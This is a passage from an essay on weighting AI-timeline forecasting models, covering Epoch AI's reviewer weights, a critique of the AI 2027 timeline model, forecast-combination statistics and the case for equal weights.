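The same five models give 16% under Respondent 5's weights and 41% under Respondent 3's. For 2100 the two get 33% and 69%. For 2030 they get 5% and 7%, because all five models give low probabilities that early. (The plain means of the first and last weight columns are 0.52 and 0.14, slightly off the published 0.50 and 0.16. The difference changes the 2050 figure by less than a point.)

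Nearly all of this disagreement among the eight reviewers comes from which style of forecasting they trust. Epoch AI calls biological anchors and brain emulation "inside-view" models, because they build a forecast from the details of how AI might develop. The other three are "outside-view" models, which rely mostly on base rates. Respondents 1, 3 and 6 gave inside-view models more than 0.7 of the weight, and their results for 2050 run from 35% to 41%. Four others gave them between 0.41 and 0.50, with results from 25% to 28%. Respondent 5 gave them 0.21. Reading the models more carefully wouldn't settle which style to trust, but a record of how each has done on similar questions might.

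Scaling the answers to sum to one also discards information. Suppose one reviewer thinks two models have a 60% and a 30% chance of being essentially accurate, and another thinks they have a 6% and a 3% chance. Both reviewers' answers become weights of 0.67 and 0.33, although the second reviewer thinks both models are almost certainly wrong.

Epoch AI warned readers not to treat the numbers as exact credences, and said they don't necessarily reflect what its staff expected all things considered. It described the review as a starting point, not an evaluation. Given those caveats, the 0.50 weight on biological anchors is a rough summary of opinion within one organization at the time.

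### Weights on methods

Reviewers also weight the parts of a single model, as Cotra does with her anchors. Her weights have a fairly clear meaning because every anchor is an estimate of the same quantity, the computation needed to train TAI.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt weighted a broader set of guides to future AI, which he also calls anchors. He gave 4 to current machine-learning systems, 3 to complex systems, 2 to thought experiments, 0.5 to evolution, 0.3 to humans, and 0.9 in total to four others. Humans and evolution, which supply all of Cotra's anchors, therefore get about 7% of the total. Steinhardt was weighting guides to future AI systems in general, and he says the right weights depend on the question, so this low share isn't a judgment of her model. The brain might be a good guide to how much computation intelligence takes even if it is a bad guide to how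 a language model fails. His weights still follow a rule that reviewers could apply to timelines, which is to give a broad class of cases more weight than a single example such as the human brain.

The AI Futures Project gives more explicit reasons for its August 2026 weights. It favours coding uplift over revenue and time horizon because of how clear each threshold is, how steady each trend is and how easy each quantity is to measure.

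Revenue extrapolation shows how a method can come to be included in a model. The project's December 2025 post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, extrapolated revenue from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. The authors gave this some weight in their overall views but left it out of the model, objecting that revenue trends change all the time and that it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI. By the following August they had tied revenue to AI capabilities instead of the calendar, so that events such as a slowdown in building data centres would also slow the revenue forecast. They still had to guess the revenue threshold for AGI. They also assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, because they expected growth to slow from the tenfold a year that Anthropic had sustained for several years.

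We can check the reasons for favouring uplift with the simple version of the method that Lifland and colleagues describe. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, and the simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles every $D$ months. If uplift is $U_0$ today and an Automated Coder corresponds to $U_{AC}$, the wait is

$$D \times \log_2 \frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1} \text{ months}.$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20, which put the threshold 21 months away. Raising the threshold to 32, as in the full model, adds less than four months. Estimates of the time-horizon threshold differ by more. In the project's 2025 model, Lifland put it at ten years and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. That 80-fold difference is 6.3 doublings, or 28 months at the 4.5 months per doubling they assumed. So the threshold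 for uplift does seem much clearer.

But uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. The wait is 13 months starting from 4 and 44 months starting from 1.04. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to join METR's study. He also thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate. Even if the true figure is between 1.7 and 4, the wait varies by ten months, which is more than the threshold accounts for. So a reviewer can give a number of months instead of a general reason like "the threshold is clearer". This doesn't show that time horizon deserves more weight than uplift, since one parameter of the time-horizon method can move the date by two decades.

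The weights made little difference in this case because the three methods gave similar dates. Reweighting them could hardly have moved the forecast as far as new evidence did. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected such an AI in 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself.

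### What a close review can find

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at an AI company do, but much faster and more cheaply. A computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal and claims no expertise in AI went through the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

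The main target was the curve for time horizons. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and the authors gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$, all the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take a finite time:

$$T_0\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{T_0}{1-0.9} = 10\,T_0.$$

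With $T_0$ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half is about ten doublings above 15 minutes, and the horizon reaches it in 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would require another 36 doublings. These would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but they add only about 15 months on this curve.

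The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve by arguing that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This answer is reasonable, but it also shows how much the curve depends on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, and the original model treated the 10% as certain.

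titotal found other problems by comparing parts of the model with one another. The model included a formula for how much AI speeds up AI research. Run backwards, the formula implied that research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. The written description fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering, but the code ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. One argument for faster-than-exponential growth was that companies now release their models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make the recent trend look steeper than it really was.

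The AI Futures Project accepted much of this. It traced the speed-up problem to a bug, withdrew the argument about release delays and paid titotal $500. Fixing the bug alone moved the median for a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own together moved the time-horizon version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's parameters. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

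### What reviewers can judge without outcomes

In the AI 2027 case, the two sides mostly agreed on what someone could check by running the code or doing the arithmetic, but they still disagreed about how AI progress works. After the critique, the AI Futures Project concluded that it should have put *more* weight on faster-than-exponential growth. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. It also argued that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on those skills should extend the horizon quickly. titotal thinks neither argument justifies the curve.

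Internal consistency is therefore the easiest thing to judge. A reviewer can check whether the code matches its description, whether parts of the model contradict each other, and whether the model roughly reproduces the past when run backwards. An outsider can do all of this without knowing when TAI will arrive.

Reviewers can also calculate how sensitive a model is to one input, but interpreting the result is harder. METR counts the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to the growth-shape parameter against it, and also warns that complex models are prone to overfitting. The April 2025 model had the same kind of parameter, but fixing its value at 10% hid the problem. If reviewers penalised sensitivity alone, model builders could avoid the penalty by leaving out uncertainty. Reviewers would do better to check whether the published distribution covers the plausible range of the inputs that matter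 most.

Reviewers can also inspect a model's data. METR's time-horizon series had 11 points when titotal wrote, and it combined three benchmarks with different properties. titotal fitted two curves to it, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six more curves that someone could defend by arguing that some of the points should be ignored. Those curves put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. A good fit to these data therefore only weakly supports any one curve, and a reviewer can establish that today.

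Coverage of known mechanisms is the hardest criterion to apply. A reviewer can list what a model leaves out, as titotal does with factors such as regulation, total investment and the supply of data, but titotal and Lifland draw opposite conclusions from such lists. titotal thinks so few data points can't support a model with many parameters. Lifland thinks a forecaster should make a best guess about every factor that matters, even without data. Each approach works well in some fields and badly in others, and only outcomes could show which suits AI timelines.

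### From a bad review to a weight

Gregory Lewis, commenting on titotal's critique, suggested building a wide ensemble that includes models in which progress slows or stops, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight. In his reply to the critique, Lifland said the model was still the "least bad" one available. Both could be right about the model's quality and still disagree about its weight, because a poor model can deserve the largest weight if the others are worse.

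A review of one model can't determine its weight unless the other models are reviewed as thoroughly. Sarma and colleagues found no such review of Cotra's model or Davidson's takeoff model. The AI Futures Project reports that correcting a few key parameter estimates in the takeoff model moves its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030, a larger shift than titotal's critique produced in the AI 2027 model. Lowering the AI 2027 model's weight because of known bugs would raise the weight of models whose bugs nobody has looked for. It would also favor modelers who publish less code, since reviewers could find fewer of their bugs.

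Reviews of ordinary depth miss a lot. The AI 2027 team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it, and the errors were still in the model when it came out. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had already looked through the simulation code and found the faster-than-exponential curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero, but who still missed how strange the curve was and other problems that titotal found. A reviewer who scores five models from their write-ups would probably catch even less.

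When a reviewer finds an error, fixing it is usually better than lowering the model's weight. The corrected AI 2027 model is a different model, with a median two years later than the original's, and any weight should go to the corrected version. Lower weights make more sense for faults that nobody can fix, such as reliance on a quantity with no agreed measure.

It isn't clear that fixing errors made this forecast more accurate, either. The original median was August 2027, and the corrected one was November 2029. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he was glad he had pushed his own forecast later than the model's. Three months later, he and his co-authors expected an AI that could replace the best researchers, a harder milestone than a superhuman coder, in 2027. If they are right, the version with the bugs will have been closer. That would be luck and wouldn't justify keeping the bugs, but it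 means that even a correct judgment of how well a model is built is only a loose guide to how accurate its date will be.

### When the reviewer already has a date in mind

A reviewer who expects TAI in the 2040s may find a model more plausible because it predicts the same decade. The model's weight then partly reflects the reviewer's own forecast. Anyone who later averages the models' combined forecast with that reviewer's forecast counts the reviewer's forecast twice.

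Epoch AI's data offer a weak test. The same eight people also weighted five forecasts made by judgment instead of an explicit model, including Cotra's personal forecast. Epoch AI noticed that people who gave more weight to that forecast tended to give more to biological anchors too. The correlation is about 0.6 across the eight but falls to about 0.3 without Respondent 3. The pattern could mean that some reviewers favoured early dates, or only that some trust Cotra's reasoning more than others do.

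The staff also seem to have kept the two exercises apart. Their weights on the judgment-based forecasts produced a 57% chance of TAI by 2050. If they had chosen model weights to match that figure, they would have put all the weight on biological anchors, whose 47% comes closest, but they gave it only about half. This isn't strong evidence, because every judgment-based forecast was at least 40%, so any weights would have produced a high number.

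A model's date does seem to be legitimate evidence about its assumptions. If a chain of reasonable-looking steps ends in an absurd result, at least one of the steps is probably wrong. For example, the insights-based model has a median after the year 3000, and a reviewer who thinks that is too late has a reason to doubt that discoveries arrive at a steady rate. That is a reason to record two weights, one for the method alone and one that also takes the date into account, so that other people can use the first without adopting the reviewer's forecast.

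Reviewers can judge a model's method before they see the date it predicts, so that the weight reflects the method alone. Lifland and colleagues say they did their best not to look at results while setting parameters in August 2026, but they disclose that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

In an earlier attempt, blinding exposed how inconsistent a forecaster's intuitions were, but it didn't keep his expectations about the pace of AI out of his final estimate. For the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, Lifland estimated how much harder some jumps in time horizon are than others, without knowing what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much effective compute as the one before. Comparing one to four weeks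 with one to four years implied 0.7. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 71 months in the first case and 17 months in the second. Lifland settled on a median of 0.92. He rejected 0.7 partly because it fitted the past badly and partly because it seemed too aggressive compared with extrapolations of other trends.

Blinding is harder for whole models, since anyone qualified to review biological anchors already knows roughly what date it gives. Blinding would work better for new models and new versions if the builders asked reviewers for weights before running the final calculation.

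### Reviewers from the same circle

All eight of Epoch AI's reviewers worked at one institute. Among the judgment-based forecasts, they gave the most weight to those from the forecasting team Samotsvety and the prediction platform Metaculus, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the reviewers' familiarity with both. Familiarity could also have affected how they weighted the models.

Averaging removes errors that reviewers make independently, but not errors they share. If every pair of $n$ reviewers has errors with a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as that of

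$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it would require knowing the right weights.

We can sometimes see the dependence. Kokotajlo's own reading of the Anthropic surveys gave a doubling time for uplift of about 3.5 months. According to Lifland and colleagues, he chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That choice lengthens the wait in the formula above from 15 months to 21. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes the authors' estimates less independent.

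In defence of such panels, few people understand these models and most of them know one another, so independent reviewers are hard to find. Epoch AI's reviewers also disagreed widely, even though they worked in the same office. But they may still have shared blind spots, since all eight gave most of their weight to biological anchors and semi-informative priors. In the case of the AI 2027 model, an outsider found the bug.

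Different tasks probably need different reviewers. Physicists, statisticians and software engineers can check a model's consistency and sensitivity even if they don't follow AI. Judging its mechanisms requires people who know how AI companies work, ideally from several organisations with different expectations. Earthquake scientists have formal procedures for choosing and questioning such panels, whereas timeline forecasters have mostly asked their colleagues.

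### A weight for "none of these"

Epoch AI's weights can't be probabilities of truth, however careful the reviewers are, because the five models overlap and could all be wrong. Reading the weights as degrees of trust avoids the overlap problem, but they still need to allow for the chance that every model is badly wrong.

The obvious remedy is to reserve some weight for "none of these". Cotra reserved 10% and assigned all of it to no TAI this century, which gave her a 47% probability of TAI by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Without the reserve, those probabilities would be 52% and 87%. With a 20% reserve, they would be 42% and 69%.

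Choosing what the reserve contains is harder than choosing its size. If a reviewer holds back 20% and doesn't say when TAI arrives in those cases, Respondent 5's figure for 2050 could be anywhere from 13% to 33%, and Respondent 3's from 33% to 53%. Each range is 20 points wide, not much less than the 25-point gap between the two respondents.

Brendan Halstead's adjustment to the AI Futures Model in August 2026 amounts to such a reserve. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that he thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. He would have got roughly the same result by reserving 20% for worlds the model doesn't describe and, in those worlds, giving the Automated Coder a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. When the adjustment is stated this way, other people can dispute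 the size of the reserve separately from the probabilities assigned within it.

Halstead and Lifland both assumed that unknown problems with the model should make the forecast later, and Cotra's reserve has the same effect. The corrections so far don't clearly support this. Fixing the AI 2027 model moved its date later, but fixing the takeoff model moved its date about ten years earlier, and Cotra's model underestimated algorithmic progress. A reserve should probably include worlds in which TAI arrives sooner than the models predict, as well as later.

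Suppose a reviewer of Epoch AI's five models reserves 20% of the weight, half for TAI before 2050 and half for no TAI this century. The combined chance of TAI by 2050 rises from 29% to 33%, and the chance by 2100 stays at about 51%. If the whole reserve went to no TAI this century, as in Cotra's model, the chance would be 23% by 2050 and 41% by 2100.

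## When are equal weights defensible?

Someone who distrusts reviewers' judgment could refuse to rank the models and give each of Epoch AI's five a weight of 0.20. The chance of TAI by 2050 is then the average of the five figures, about 20%, instead of 29%. People defend equal weights with two different arguments. The first is the principle of indifference, usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you have no reason to think one possibility likelier than another, you should give them the same probability, which for models means the same weight. The second argument is statistical. Forecasters who estimate weights from past results get them somewhat wrong, and these errors often do enough harm that a simple average is more accurate.

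The indifference argument for equal weights requires no data. The statistical argument comes from fields such as economics, where forecasters can check their results against many outcomes, and it applies to timeline models only by analogy.

### How much is the best weight worth?

Suppose two models each forecast a date, and neither is too early or too late on average. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of their errors in years, which measure how far off each model typically is, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors. If model 1 gets weight $w$ and model 2 gets $1-w$, the expected squared error of the combined date is

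$$V(w) = w^2 s_1^2 + (1-w)^2 s_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\, r s_1 s_2.$$

Plotted against $w$, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

$$2w s_1^2 - 2(1-w) s_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\, r s_1 s_2 = 0.$$

Solving for $w$ gives the best weight on model 1:

$$w_1 = \frac{s_2^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}.$$

Choosing weights from past errors goes back to Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers this way and found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set alone.

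Now suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 years for model 1 and 15 years for model 2, with a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives model 1 a weight of (225 − 75)/(100 + 225 − 150), or 0.86. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for this weight and three others.

| Weight on the better model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0.86 (the best weight) | 9.8 years |
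| 0.69 (the formula with $r$ set to zero) | 10.1 years |
| 0.50 (equal weights) | 10.9 years |
| 0.14 (the best weights, put on the wrong models) | 13.6 years |

Compared with equal weights, using the best weights reduces the error by 1.1 years, and swapping them increases it by 2.7 years. In squared error, the increase is three times the reduction. This ratio holds for any two unbiased models, because $V$ rises with the square of the distance from the best weight, and the swapped weight is twice as far from it as an even split is. So a weight of 0.86 on the model believed to be better beats equal weights, on average, only for someone who is more than 75% sure which model is better.

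A less confident person should move only part of the way from equal weights. Someone who is 60% sure should put 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or 0.57, on the model they favour. That reduces the typical error by only about two weeks compared with equal weights, which is too little to be worth arguing over.

The example assumes that the forecaster knows both standard deviations and the correlation, but nobody knows these for timeline models. The correlation matters especially, because the best weight on model 1 rises from 0.69 when $r$ is zero to 1 when $r$ is two thirds. Above that, the formula gives model 2 a negative weight. The example also assumes that neither model is biased. If both models put TAI ten years too late, the typical error is 14.0 years with the best weights and 14.8 with equal weights, and much of it comes from the shared bias, which no weighting can remove.

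### The forecast combination puzzle

Estimated weights ought to beat equal weights whenever the models differ in accuracy, but in practice they often don't. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this puzzle in 2004, but others had noticed it long before. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works and found that simple methods often did reasonably well against complex ones. In one forecasting competition with 1,001 economic series, for instance, a simple average of the forecasts did better than the other combination method the organisers tried.

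Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared a simple average with estimated optimal weights, using forecasts of American gross national product (GNP) from four leading econometric models. The forecasts covered growth in nominal and real GNP, each from one to four quarters ahead, with 45 or 46 observations for each of the eight cases. They estimated the weights from the previous 20 observations and scored the results only on later ones. The simple average had a lower average squared error in seven of the eight cases. For nominal GNP one quarter ahead, its error was 18.17, against 25.28 for the estimated weights.

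The estimated weights did badly mainly because the four models made such similar errors, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. When correlations are that high, a small mistake in estimating them changes the weights greatly. In one quarter, when the weights were estimated from only five observations, the models forecast growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the "optimal" combination forecast −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%. Weights calculated without the correlations did about as well as the simple average.

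Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this kind of estimation error, and support the explanation with simulations and a fresh look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory. If the estimated weight $\hat{w}$ is independent of the two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, estimating it adds

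$$\mathrm{var}(\hat{w}) \times \mathrm{var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

to the expected squared error. Equal weights avoid this term because nobody has to estimate them. In the example with errors of 10 and 15 years, the variance of the difference is 175, and using equal weights instead of the best ones adds 22.3 to the squared error. Equal weights therefore win if the estimated weight has a standard deviation above 0.36.

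Claeskens and colleagues also ran a million simulations for each of several settings. In each simulation they generated a series of 30 observations and forecast the next value twice, once from the latest observation and once from the one before it. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, estimating the optimal weight made the error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast's typical error was about one and a half times the other's, as in the example above, estimating the weight reduced the variance by about 15%.

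The case for equal weights depends on how much the models differ in accuracy and how many outcomes are available. If errors are independent from case to case and normally distributed, estimating the weight by least squares from $n$ past cases adds $V_{\min}/(n-2)$ to the expected squared error, where $V_{\min}$ is the expected squared error with the best weight. For models with errors of 10 and 15 years, seven cases are enough for the estimated weight to beat equal weights. For errors of 10 and 11 years, it takes 85 cases, and even the best weight would reduce the error by less than a month.

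Estimated weights do sometimes beat equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the simple average. In a later competition covering 100,000 series, the runner-up used an algorithm that had learned from the whole collection how to weight nine models, according to Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) in *Forecast combinations*. A simple average still came third on the yearly series, but with that much data, estimating the weights is worthwhile.

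Weak tests may explain some of the puzzle. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that uncertainty about the models themselves can easily hide large differences between two ways of weighting them. A study that finds no advantage for more sophisticated weights might therefore have been unable to detect one. Smith and Wallis similarly concluded that in one of Stock and Watson's examples the simple average's advantage was too small to matter in practice.

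### What carries over to timeline models

Reviewers choose the weights on timeline models, so the noise in those weights comes from differences in judgment rather than estimation error. The weights that Epoch AI's eight reviewers gave biological anchors have a standard deviation of 0.22. In the two-model example, judged weights that varied this much around the best weight would add about 9 to the squared error, while equal weights would add 22. Disagreement among reviewers is therefore not enough to justify equal weights. It matters more whether their weights centre on the right model, which we can check only against outcomes.

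The economic evidence also comes mostly from models of similar quality. Clemen and Winkler thought equal weights reasonable as long as the forecasters are "all in the same 'league'", and called for research on cases where accuracy differs more. Epoch AI's five models have medians from 2052 to after 3000. Some of them must be very far from the true date, though nobody can yet prove which.

Clemen and Winkler also tested a method that starts by assuming forecasters are exchangeable, meaning equally accurate and equally correlated with one another. The user chooses how many past cases this assumption counts for, and real cases can then move the weights away from equality. On the GNP data, the method did about as well as the simple average. Because there are no real cases for arrival dates, it would return exactly equal weights, but only because it started with them. Until there are outcomes,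 the statistical argument for equal weights depends on the argument from indifference.

Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with equal weights and using different ones when forecasters have good knowledge of the subject or of which method should be most accurate. Under this advice, the choice of weights for timeline models depends on whether the reviewers know enough about either.

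### Indifferent between what?

The principle of indifference can't be applied until someone has decided which possibilities to count. It works well for a die because the six faces differ only in their markings, so each gets a probability of one sixth. Counting "six" and "not six" as the two possibilities would wrongly give them even odds. For many questions, there is no obvious way to decide which possibilities to count.

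Suppose all we know about the compute requirement is that it lies between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, the range of Cotra's anchors. Someone who is indifferent between orders of magnitude gives a 50% chance that it is below 10³⁴·⁵. Someone who is indifferent between numbers of FLOP gives a chance of about one in three million, because nearly all the numbers in the range are close to the top. Most forecasters would choose orders of magnitude because they know something about how computation grows, not because of indifference.

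Counting models causes the same trouble. Equal weights on Epoch AI's five give

$$\frac{47 + 11 + 8 + 25 + 8}{5} = 19.8\%$$

by 2050. Now suppose two research groups each publish a refinement of biological anchors that keeps its main assumptions and also gives 47%. Equal weights on the seven models give 193/7, or about 28%. The combined forecast has risen by eight points, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

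The number of models can also push the forecast down. If Davidson had published the calendar-year, researcher-year and computation versions of semi-informative priors as three separate models, each giving 11% by 2050, equal weights would give 17%. If Cotra had published her six anchors separately, they would hold 60% of the weight. The forecast shouldn't depend on whether a researcher writes one long report or several short ones.

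These examples are close to what has happened. If we add Davidson's takeoff model and the AI Futures Model to the five, three of the seven models depend on a compute requirement. Researchers may build such models because the approach is promising, and their number would then be weak evidence for it. But researchers also build them because earlier models gave them something to improve and because data on computation are easy to get.

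### Families and shared inputs

One repair is to divide the weight equally among families of models and then among the members of each family. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) does something similar for statistical models with many possible explanatory variables. It groups the variables by how strongly they are correlated, gives each group the same total prior probability, and divides that probability within the group. Adding a variable to one group then doesn't reduce the prior probability of the other groups.

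A different repair reduces a model's weight according to how much it shares with the rest. If $S_{ij}$ is the overlap between models $i$ and $j$, from 0 for none to 1 for duplicates, and each model overlaps completely with itself, one simple rule is

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\sum_j S_{ij}}.$$

Three models that overlap by 0.8 with one another each get 1/2.6, or 0.38, of the weight of a model that shares nothing with the others. This rule gives the weights that minimise the squared error of a combined date if all the models are equally accurate, the related models' errors have a correlation equal to their overlap, and the other models' errors are independent.

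The table applies both repairs to the chance of TAI by 2050, before and after the two refinements of biological anchors appear. The last two rows assume that the original five don't overlap.

| Rule | Five models | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each model | 19.8% | 27.6% |
| Half for inside-view models, half for outside-view models | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Five equal families, with refinements sharing the weight of biological anchors | 19.8% | 19.8% |
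| Lower weights for an overlap of 0.8 | 19.8% | 20.6% |
| Lower weights for an overlap of 0.5 | 19.8% | 22.3% |

Dividing the models into inside-view and outside-view families only partly solves the problem, because refinements of biological anchors still reduce the weight on whole brain emulation, the other inside-view model. Putting biological anchors and its refinements on their own branch within the inside-view family would keep that weight at 22.5%.

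But somebody has to choose the families, and this choice can matter as much as the number of models did. Whole brain emulation depends on projections of computation, so it could share a family with biological anchors. Semi-informative priors and phase transitions both use historical base rates and could form a second, leaving the insights-based model alone in a third. Equal weights on those three families give 18%, while equal weights on just two, biological anchors and everything else, give 30%.

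Weighting by family doesn't require equal weights within each family. If each of Epoch AI's two families gets half the weight, divided among its models in proportion to the staff's average weights, the result is 28%. That seems better than the 22.5% from equal weights within families, because none of the eight reviewers thought brain emulation should count as much as biological anchors.

The overlap rule suits models that share only some assumptions. Davidson's takeoff model, for example, keeps Cotra's requirement but changes how fast effective compute grows. Overlap is hard to measure without a history of errors to correlate. One option is to change a shared input, such as the growth of spending on training runs, and record whether the models' dates move together. This would miss any shared mistake that neither model represents as an input, such as a belief that computation is the main bottleneck.

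Any repair should reduce weights for shared inputs, not for similar dates. If two groups reach the same decade from unrelated evidence, their agreement is a reason for more confidence, which a rule that treated them as duplicates would ignore. The three methods in the August 2026 AI Futures Model give similar dates and are an intermediate case, because they use different measurements to set the requirement but rely on the same projection of effective compute.

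Statisticians have other remedies for duplicates, but they designed them for different problems. George, in *Dilution Priors*, suggests several ways to set prior weights that compensate for redundant models, including adjusting for how closely the models' explanatory variables are correlated. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes stacking as immune to duplicated models, so stacking doesn't need these adjustments, but it does need resolved cases.

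### Choosing the list is already weighting

Leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues make this point about forecast combination in general, where analysts often discard the weakest models before averaging the rest. They describe one procedure that removes models less accurate than a naive benchmark, then screens out pairs whose errors are highly correlated. Equal weights then apply only to the models that passed both tests. Timeline forecasters can't run either test on arrival dates, so they choose which models to include by judgment or convenience.

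Epoch AI included only models that were explained in detail and easy to summarise as probabilities. It left out Kokotajlo's forecast because it came with less explanation, and David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory* because it gave no explicit forecast. These rules are sensible for a literature review, but as a weighting scheme they give Kokotajlo's early forecast zero weight because he hadn't written enough about it. A sixth model with a 90% chance of TAI by 2050 would have raised the equal-weight average from 20% to 32%, which is higher than the figure from the staff's own weights.

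Dropping models has effects of similar size. The equal-weight average falls to 13% without biological anchors and rises to 28% without the insights-based and phase transitions models. Armstrong recommends combining five or more methods with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme forecasts. If we drop the highest and one of the lowest, the average for 2050 is 15%. But the highest forecast comes from biological anchors, the model that Epoch AI's staff trusted most.

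An equal-weight average can reproduce almost any set of weights if the list of models is flexible enough. A list of 100 entries, with 50 versions of biological anchors, 28 of semi-informative priors, 16 of phase transitions, and 3 each of the insights-based and brain emulation models, gives Epoch AI's published weights. Equal weights restrain a forecaster only if the forecaster can't choose the list after seeing the dates. That requires a written rule for which models qualify and how to group them, preferably written by someone who hasn't yet calculated the combined forecast.

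## When should a near-term prediction count for or against a model?

A forecaster who starts from equal weights, or from reviewers' judgment, still has to decide what evidence should change them. Near-term predictions are the obvious candidate, because anyone can check a forecast of next year's training runs in a year or so. But a model can get many such forecasts right and still have a bad arrival date. A prediction should move the weights only if it meets four conditions:

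- The rival models disagree about it. If two models both give an event an 80% chance, the ratio of their likelihoods is one when the event happens and one when it doesn't.
- The forecaster fixed it in advance, along with the rule for scoring it.
- Somebody can score it, with a measurement error that is small compared with the disagreement between the models.
- It bears on something that drives the arrival date. A forecast of how many people will use chatbots next year probably doesn't.

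The scoring rule matters because graders can choose which metrics to use and how to combine them. When the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with events in August 2026, progress was roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on those choices. Research speed-up scored worse than the other metrics, partly because the project had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start.

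### Growth and the requirement

A date from a compute-based model depends on how fast effective compute grows and how far it has to go. Let $E_0$ be effective compute today, $R$ the requirement, and $g$ the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that effective compute gains in a year. If growth is steady,

$$\text{years to TAI} = \frac{G}{g}, \qquad G = \log_{10}\frac{R}{E_0}.$$

Tenfold yearly growth means $g=1$, and fourfold growth means $g=0.6$.

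Suppose two models both predict that effective compute will grow tenfold a year, but one puts the requirement for TAI 6 orders of magnitude away and the other 12, so their dates are 6 and 12 years from now. Data on chips, spending and algorithms can test the growth forecast, but they can't favor either model, because both models have the same probability distribution over growth rates. If growth turns out to be fivefold a year, the waits become 8.6 and 17.2 years, still a factor of two apart. Unless the models differ in other predictions, no evidence will favor one over the other until one of the dates is close enough for TAI's arrival or absence to count.

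Growth is also hard to measure because part of it comes from better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra training compute raises capability, and attributes the rest of the progress to algorithms. In its central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but estimates across the three families range from no improvement to a 50-fold fall. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 20 years to close at the low end of that range and about 5 years at the high end. A model that assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year and one that assumes tenfold could therefore both pass this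 test.

### A better score and a worse date

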